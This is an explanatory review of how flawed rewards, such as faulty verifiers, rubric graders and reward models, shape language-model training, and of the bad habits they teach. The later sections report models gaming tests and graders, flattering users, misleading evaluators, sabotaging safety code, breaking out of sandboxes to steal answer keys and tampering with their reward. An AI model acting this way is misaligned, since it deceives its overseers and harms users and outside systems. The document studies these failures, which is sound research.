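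Real training takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share. Suppose a policy sometimes answers "17" to multiplication problems, always wrongly. When the checker accepts "17" on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and when the checker rejects it, the update makes it less likely on all of them. Li and colleagues derive a rough rule for the combined effect. Updates from other problems make the error more likely, relative to the correct answer, if the share of problems where the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. An error accepted on 30% of problems could therefore spread while the pass rate is 20% and shrink once it reaches 50%. The share is weighted, so a problem counts more if the policy is likely to give that wrong answer there.

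One experiment trained a very small network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. The network was small enough that the exact probability of every possible answer could be calculated. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were errors. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, with a true accuracy of 97%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it rose to 16%, with a true accuracy of 84%.

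The increase to 16% is unreliable because it comes mainly from one of ten runs, and the median run ended below its starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, however, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At still higher rates, even errors specific to one problem grew. The link between an error's growth and the number of problems that accept it was more robust. It disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

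This might explain the conflicting studies. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment each exploited a gap in one task's tests, while rewriting the test file works on every problem in *Countdown-Code*. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the weighted share in those experiments. Their rule also doesn't quite fit Zhang's result for the main model, where the share of accepted errors stayed level instead of shrinking.

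### The condition for accepted errors to grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general condition. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Every response is then correct (G), an accepted error (H) or rejected (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. If q is the share of accepted responses that are errors, then q grows exactly when

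(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It measures whether learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still because they skip the difficult cases. An update towards shorter programs then favours the accepted errors most, so the term is positive. The term is negative if the update favours correct responses more.

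The second term is called hack bias, and it is never negative. Errors that the checker accepts earn reward, so training makes the policy more likely to produce them. The more common these errors already are, the stronger this effect is.

The simplest case is a single prompt with one response of each kind and a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. The leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2q, so accepted errors grow relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In a network with shared parameters, leakage can be positive, and errors can then grow from any starting share.

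Correct responses can become more common even as a larger share of accepted responses are wrong. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while that share rises from 20% to 40%, correct responses increase from 40% to 48% of the total. If the share rises to 60% instead, they fall to 32%. Moya and colleagues saw both outcomes in a simulation. The reward rose in all three cases, but correctness improved when errors started at 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

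### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues proved that no method based only on the rewards, gradients and responses from a training run is guaranteed to detect errors that the checker accepted.

The proof compares two training runs with the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and random numbers. In the first run, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so both runs produce the same responses, rewards and updates at every step, and their records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, which means it either gives a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

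For the same reason, no remedy is guaranteed to work. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B, but only one is correct. Making B less likely without harming A is right if B is the error and wrong if A is, and the record looks the same in both cases. A KL penalty does not help, because it also depends only on the policy and the verifier.

These results apply only to methods with no other knowledge of the task. They do not apply to Helff and colleagues' renaming test, which uses the fact that a real rule does not depend on the names of the trains. A person who reads a response and sees that it rewrites the test that checks it is also using outside knowledge.

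### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues add such knowledge through audits, each of which reveals whether an accepted response is truly correct. Their correction takes the direction that makes the audited errors less likely, removes the part that would speed up or slow down the growth of verifier reward, and moves the policy along what remains. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability this correction takes from errors goes to correct responses.

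The correction guarantees fewer errors and more correct responses if the audits cover every error the policy makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. Auditing only some errors can also work if the changes that suppress them also suppress the rest. Both cases assume that the verifier never rejects correct responses. If it did reject some, the policy might abandon them, and total correctness could fall even as accepted errors decline.

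They tested the correction on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses.

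After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct. With the correction and audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were. The test was favourable because all the errors came from the same gap and a program could supply perfect audits. Human auditors would make mistakes, and paying them to check a quarter of the responses would be expensive.

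Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten undid most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau. With the trigger "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent it. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

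### Testing the checker before training

Developers can also look for a verifier's errors before a policy learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, as software testers do with programs, by feeding it many unusual inputs to expose its faults. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

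The benefit of fixing a checker depends on which errors are removed, as well as how many. In a multiplication task, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors in which the checker accepted a wrong answer. One repair removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted only on single problems. After training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 percentage points.

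Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested how well an audit predicts damage in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and names the features of the request that were relevant. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the features that determined each decision can be computed. The true reward combines the share of named features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that the model names. If three features decide the outcome, naming only those three scores 1, while naming those three and five others scores about 0.55.

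A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with the exact reward and with several faulty versions of it. Each version's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, was measured before training. The model's true reward before reinforcement learning was 0.731.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | Final proxy reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
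| Whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Share of the relevant features named | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The middle two rewards do not penalise irrelevant features, and the policies trained on them learned to name more and more of these features. The reward for the decision alone had by far the highest selection error but did slightly less damage, because the policy learned almost nothing from it. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

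Arunkumar and colleagues therefore combine selection error with two other measurements: whether the checker tends to score too high or too low, and how often a short trial run gives every response the same reward. Together, the three measurements predicted what kind of failure each checker would cause, but they did not reliably predict its size. In all ten replication runs, the reward for naming enough features produced a worse policy than the exact reward, but the gap varied widely and was statistically clear in only seven.

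## What can be done where only part of a task can be checked?

Even a checker that makes no mistakes may cover only part of a task. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but cannot assess the explanation's quality. Developers often add a language model or a reward model to score the rest. The result then depends on how well that model scores and on how much of the task the rule, reference answer or list of criteria covers.

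### A checked constraint and an unchecked request

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested models on requests with added constraints that a program could check. Three language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average score of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program gave this answer full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00.

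Training on the program's verdicts encourages such answers. Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following) as a remedy. They trained Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, in five configurations. The table gives average results on IFBench, a benchmark of requests with checkable constraints.

| Training | Prompts with constraints met | Quality (1–10) |
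|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program's reward alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training with the program's reward alone lowered quality by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts whose constraints the model had met beforehand.

Bayes' rule explains what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

log P(y|x, c) = log P(c|x, y) + log P(y|x) − log P(c|x)

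The last term is the same for every response. The result of the program's check stands in for the first term, which concerns whether the response meets the constraint. The reward omits the second term, the probability of the response given the request alone. The policy therefore loses no reward for answering a request for an explanation with a bare string of numbers, even though that answer is improbable.

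Simply adding this probability as a bonus caused a different failure. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is highly predictable. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF instead rewards probabilities within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The two answers' average log-probabilities per token, given the request alone, set the lower and upper ends of the range. Suppose these are −1.8 and −1.2. A response that meets the constraint gets a reward of 1.1 if it averages −1.5, inside the range, but only 1 if it averages −6, as a bare string of numbers might. A repetitive response that averages −0.5 gets no reward.

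This kept quality at its original level but lost more than half of the improvement in meeting constraints. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. With a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality, training Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of prompts with constraints met only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF.

The program checked the constraints correctly, so the limit came from the specification. CALIF does not fully remove this limit, because it never checks whether an answer is right and relies on the original model already answering the request well. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave the bonus for high scores from a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-4B with reasoning reached a quality of 5.32, compared with 4.95 under CALIF, but met constraints slightly less often.

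### Comparing an answer with a reference

Some questions have a right answer that people can word in many ways. Suppose the question is why central banks raise interest rates when inflation is high, and the reference answer is "to reduce demand". If a response concludes that higher rates make households and firms spend less, a program that looks for the reference text gives the response 0. A language model that reads the question, the conclusion and the reference can recognise that the answers match and give the response 1. The model can also give a soft score, such as 0.8 if it assigns 80% probability to the verdict "correct".

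*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared text matching with a grader model on exam questions, using Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. With 30,000 training examples, text matching gave 57.2% accuracy in mathematics and 24.2% in college subjects such as medicine, law and economics. A 7-billion-parameter grader raised these figures to 62.5% and 27.3%. With soft scores, accuracy in the college subjects reached 31.2%.

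In another set of runs, more training widened the gap between text matching and the grader. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 100,000 lowered accuracy in the college subjects from 26.2% to 16.9% with text matching, but raised it from 30.8% to 35.0% with the grader. Text matching was evidently the limit in the first case. It was too crude for this data, since even the mathematics questions had reference answers averaging 34 to 54 words.

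When a model does the matching, its ability also affects the results. Training with an off-the-shelf grader of 7 billion parameters gave 58.8% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 62.7% for one of 72 billion. The small grader caught up after Su and colleagues fine-tuned it on 160,000 of the large one's judgements. The large model also marked the final tests, which may have favoured policies trained on its judgements, although its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

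*RLPR* (2025) removes the separate grader and uses the policy's own probability of the reference answer as the reward. For tasks without a single right answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference and penalises excessive length. When training this reward model, the developers also reduced its reward if it chose the better response for a bad reason. This improved the policy trained with it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

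### A rule that limits a learned score

A rule and a reward model tend to make opposite mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 750 responses to mathematical problems whose answers are hard to mark automatically. The best rule accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold rejected only 8% of the correct answers but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

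The HERO method uses the rule to divide responses into accepted and rejected, then uses the reward model to rank the responses within each group. It rescales the learned scores to a narrow band around 1 for accepted responses and around 0 for rejected ones. Suppose the prompt is to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0, the rule accepts only "1, 3", and each band extends 0.05 either way.

| Response | Rule | Learned score | HERO reward |
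|---|---|---|---|
| "1, 3", clear working | Accepts | 6 | 1.05 |
| "1, 3", confused working | Accepts | 2 | 0.95 |
| "3 or 1", clear working | Rejects | 5 | 0.05 |
| "1" | Rejects | 1 | 0.00 |
| "7" | Rejects | −3 | −0.05 |

A rejected response can't earn more than an accepted one, however high its learned score. The third response is correct but earns far less than the first two, though still more than the wrong answers.

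If the rule rejects every response in a group, only the learned scores differ, and GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation would scale these small differences up to the same spread as in any other group. In such groups, the rule does not protect against a reward model's errors.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, after a round of imitation training. The table gives the average accuracy on problems that are easy or hard to mark automatically. GPT-4o marked the answers to the hard-to-mark problems.

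| Training problems | Test problems | Before | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to mark | Easy to mark | 48.2% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to mark | Hard to mark | 47.1% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to mark | Easy to mark | 48.2% | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to mark | Hard to mark | 47.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead was large only after training on problems that the rule could mark reliably. After training on hard-to-mark problems, HERO was little better than the reward model alone, probably because the rule rejected many correct answers. The lead was also smaller for a second starting model, at about 2 points on both kinds of test after training on easy-to-mark problems.

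A larger reward model did not help HERO much. Going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on the easy-to-mark tests by 0.8 points but lowered it on one hard-to-mark test by 1.8 points, so the rule's coverage seems to have limited HERO more than the reward model's size did. Ranking the responses the rule rejected helped more than ranking those it accepted, as one would expect if some of the rejected ones were correct.

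### Grading against a rubric

In a rubric reward, each written criterion usually has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the grader marks as met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Suppose a user asks why blood counts fall during pregnancy. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass, 3 for advising the user to see a doctor and 2 for making no medical errors. A response that meets the first two criteria but contains a medical error earns 8 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.8.

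Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two graders. They checked both graders against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was never used to supply the reward. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

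Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Subject | Weaker grader, first to last | Stronger grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weaker grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Part of the increase in rejected credits may reflect slower progress, since errors make up more of the new credits once real improvements become rare. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

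The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They (1) accepted part of what a criterion required, such as two symptoms instead of three, (2) credited claims that the response only implied, or (3) accepted statements that were related to the right point but didn't make it. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of the three kinds was almost the same. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker grader to a similar degree. In these runs, the learned part of the reward limited training, and a better grader raised that limit.

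### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The rubrics also left out much of what makes an answer good, and a better grader did not solve that problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The models also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

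| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style feature. Less than 9% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

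Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When responses to a prompt met more of the content criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The overall ratings depend partly on the judges' instructions, which were to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. No doctors compared the responses, and the team trained each configuration only once. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

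Still, the same judges compared results with and without the rubric, so a weak grader cannot explain the reversal. The rubric set the limit here, although the grader also mattered. In an analysis of all four main runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

More criteria against errors and padding might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead changes how the criteria count. It borrows a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates. Depending on the policy, typical responses were 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than with ordinary rubric training, though shorter responses are not necessarily more accurate.

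### Checklists and reward models on the same prompts

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared written criteria with learned preferences. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate two responses to each prompt in a set of real user requests. They then used either a checklist or a reward model to choose the better response, and trained the model with DPO on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences.

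A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each prompt and scored the responses on every item, with help from a program on items that code could check. For one prompt, a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the checklist covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. With the checklist, the model gave a correct translation 95.2 out of 100 and a garbled mixture of languages 0, but without it, the model gave both 100.

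| Test | Before | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | 72B judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general, style-adjusted) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
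| AlpacaEval (general, length-adjusted) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Checklists did best on the three tests that consist of lists of requirements, while Skywork did best on both tests of general requests. However, only checklists improved all five scores. Both reward models ranked responses better than checklists did on most of RewardBench, but this again did not ensure a better policy.

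The checklist's grader was also much larger than the reward models, which had 27 and 8 billion parameters. Size alone cannot explain its success, because the same grader did worse on every test without a checklist. The FollowBench score was 75.3 when the model wrote the checklist by listing how several responses of varying quality could fail, and 72.8 when it wrote the checklist from the prompt alone. The grader was the same throughout, so these differences came from the checklist.

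The policy also exploited gaps in early checklists, sometimes by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

Written criteria can also supplement a reward model instead of replacing it. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a reasoning model explain the preferences in 256 pairs of responses, then turned its reasoning into general rules. During training, a smaller model checked each response against the rules, and the share of rules the response met was added to an ordinary reward model's score. A Llama-3-8B policy trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for one trained on the reward model alone.

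The extracted rules alone do not explain this gain. Wang and Xiong also rescaled the rule score and told the checker to credit a response only if it was concise. Without these two changes, the win rate was 14.5%, slightly below that of the reward model alone.

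## Which bad habits does each kind of reward teach?

A flawed reward can hold a policy back, and it also teaches the policy whatever behaviour earns undeserved points. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives two typical proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation and unit tests for working code. A policy can improve its ratings by pleasing users, and its test results by bypassing the tests.

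It is hard to show that a habit came from a particular reward, because developers usually change the data, the prompts and several rewards between one model and the next. The strongest evidence therefore comes from experiments that change only the reward.

### Longer answers

People often approve flawed answers if they are long, and reward models trained on these choices learn to favour length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a policy trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality.

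The link between a reward model's preference for length and longer answers is fairly firm, because researchers can measure the preference and then watch answers grow during training, as Lanchantin and colleagues did. DPO can pick up the same preference, since it learns from the same kind of comparisons. But we can't tell from long answers alone which kind of reward caused them, because rubric rewards can also favour length, as they did in the medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues.

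### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it shouldn't. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

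OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

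Giving user feedback more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, even if neither reward becomes less accurate. Suppose the primary reward gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50%, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70.

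OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it was an early assessment rather than an experimental result. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and the withdrawal reversed them all at once, so it couldn't separate their effects. A training run without the feedback reward would show how much that reward contributed. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had simply attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

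The usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but their approval is a poor measure of whether a model pleases users too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

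When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, sycophancy also occurred regularly in Claude models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI wrote in its own account of the tests that its newer model, GPT-5, showed substantial improvement.

### A verbal habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a less serious habit to its cause much more precisely. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

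The words were concentrated among users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with the words.

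OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also fine-tuned later models on some of the model's responses. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This evidence is stronger than that for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI compared the reward's scores on the same tasks. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so that model's behavior doesn't show whether these changes worked.

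### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen and colleagues provide firmer evidence about a more serious habit. In a controlled experiment, they asked people to judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

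Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

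| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, people approved the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the increase.

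The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and evaluators found their invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they were not making less effort.

To check whether flaws in the reward were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than it had under the flawed reward. The comparison is cleanest for the programs, where the rewards differed only in whether a program had to pass the two easiest tests or the full set, which averaged 34. For the questions, the true reward scored only the choice and ignored the argument, so training no longer rewarded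 persuasiveness.

In the programming task, a program computed the reward, but the model still learned to mislead people because the reward checked roughly what people would check. The habits a reward teaches therefore don't depend only on whether it is learned or programmed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. Zhang's small test suites did little harm, but those tasks were short and simple, and the tests weren't deliberately chosen to be the easiest.

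### Passing the check without doing the task

When a program supplies the reward, a policy can also learn to pass the check without doing the work, as some models did in *Countdown-Code* and in the train tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 released models for this habit. The models used software tools for jobs with several steps, such as processing data or searching logs. They could do each job honestly or take a shortcut, such as copying leftover grading information, inventing intermediate results or changing how the program measured success.

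DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four types of task. The two share a pretrained model, but R1-Zero then learned almost entirely from programmed rewards, which suggests that such rewards encourage cheating. Thaman calls the comparison observational, however, because the models' entire post-training differed. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly with programmed rewards, and it did not train R1-Zero to imitate good answers. Such training might have taught R1-Zero more about what users want.

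Models from other companies showed the same pattern. The shortcut rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, a reasoning model that relied more on reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut on the standard tasks, even though their training included reinforcement learning, so the habit is not inevitable. When Thaman made the honest solution harder without changing the shortcuts, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. Sonnet's rate rose to 1.8% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%.

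Most of the cheating was unnecessary. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models that displayed their reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut in 72% of the episodes of cheating, often describing it as a sensible way to save time.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

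A model that cheats on coding tasks might also learn to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in prompts. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. An environment is a task together with the tools and the program that scores the result.

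The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' values. When the team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF restored good behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

How far the misbehaviour spread also depended on the prompts used in training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it spread least in models whose prompts encouraged the cheating and most in models warned against it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. The company says it now trains Claude with prompts that permit cheating, in case some cheating goes undetected.

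Qi, Wright and colleagues reported an experiment closer to a full training run in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's largest models, on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. They consider the result a plausible picture of what training would have produced if Anthropic had not put significant effort into preventing and detecting such cheating.

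The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went well beyond cheating on code. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave dangerous advice about weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score.

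But in tests with no clear grader, or with no reward to gain by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but the team could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for this kind of behaviour, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

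The starting version of Hacker-Opus never launched an unauthorised attack in these simulations, so the additional training changed its behaviour. But this comparison does not separate the effect of flawed environments from that of more reinforcement learning, as an equally long run on sound environments would. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that cheating in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real attacks by AI agents in 2026. When Anthropic recreated an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in a simulation, two newer Claude models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at concerning rates.

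### Why did the misbehaviour spread in only one study?

The two Anthropic studies differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered. MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a pretrained model and gave it descriptions of the cheating, which may have influenced how the model interpreted cheating. Qi and colleagues used a much wider range of flawed environments and a starting model that already behaved well in the attack simulations. Training on many kinds of graded tasks may also have taught Hacker-Opus that the grader is what they have in common.

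Different tests probably do not explain the result. Both teams looked for sabotage of research, and only the earlier one found it.

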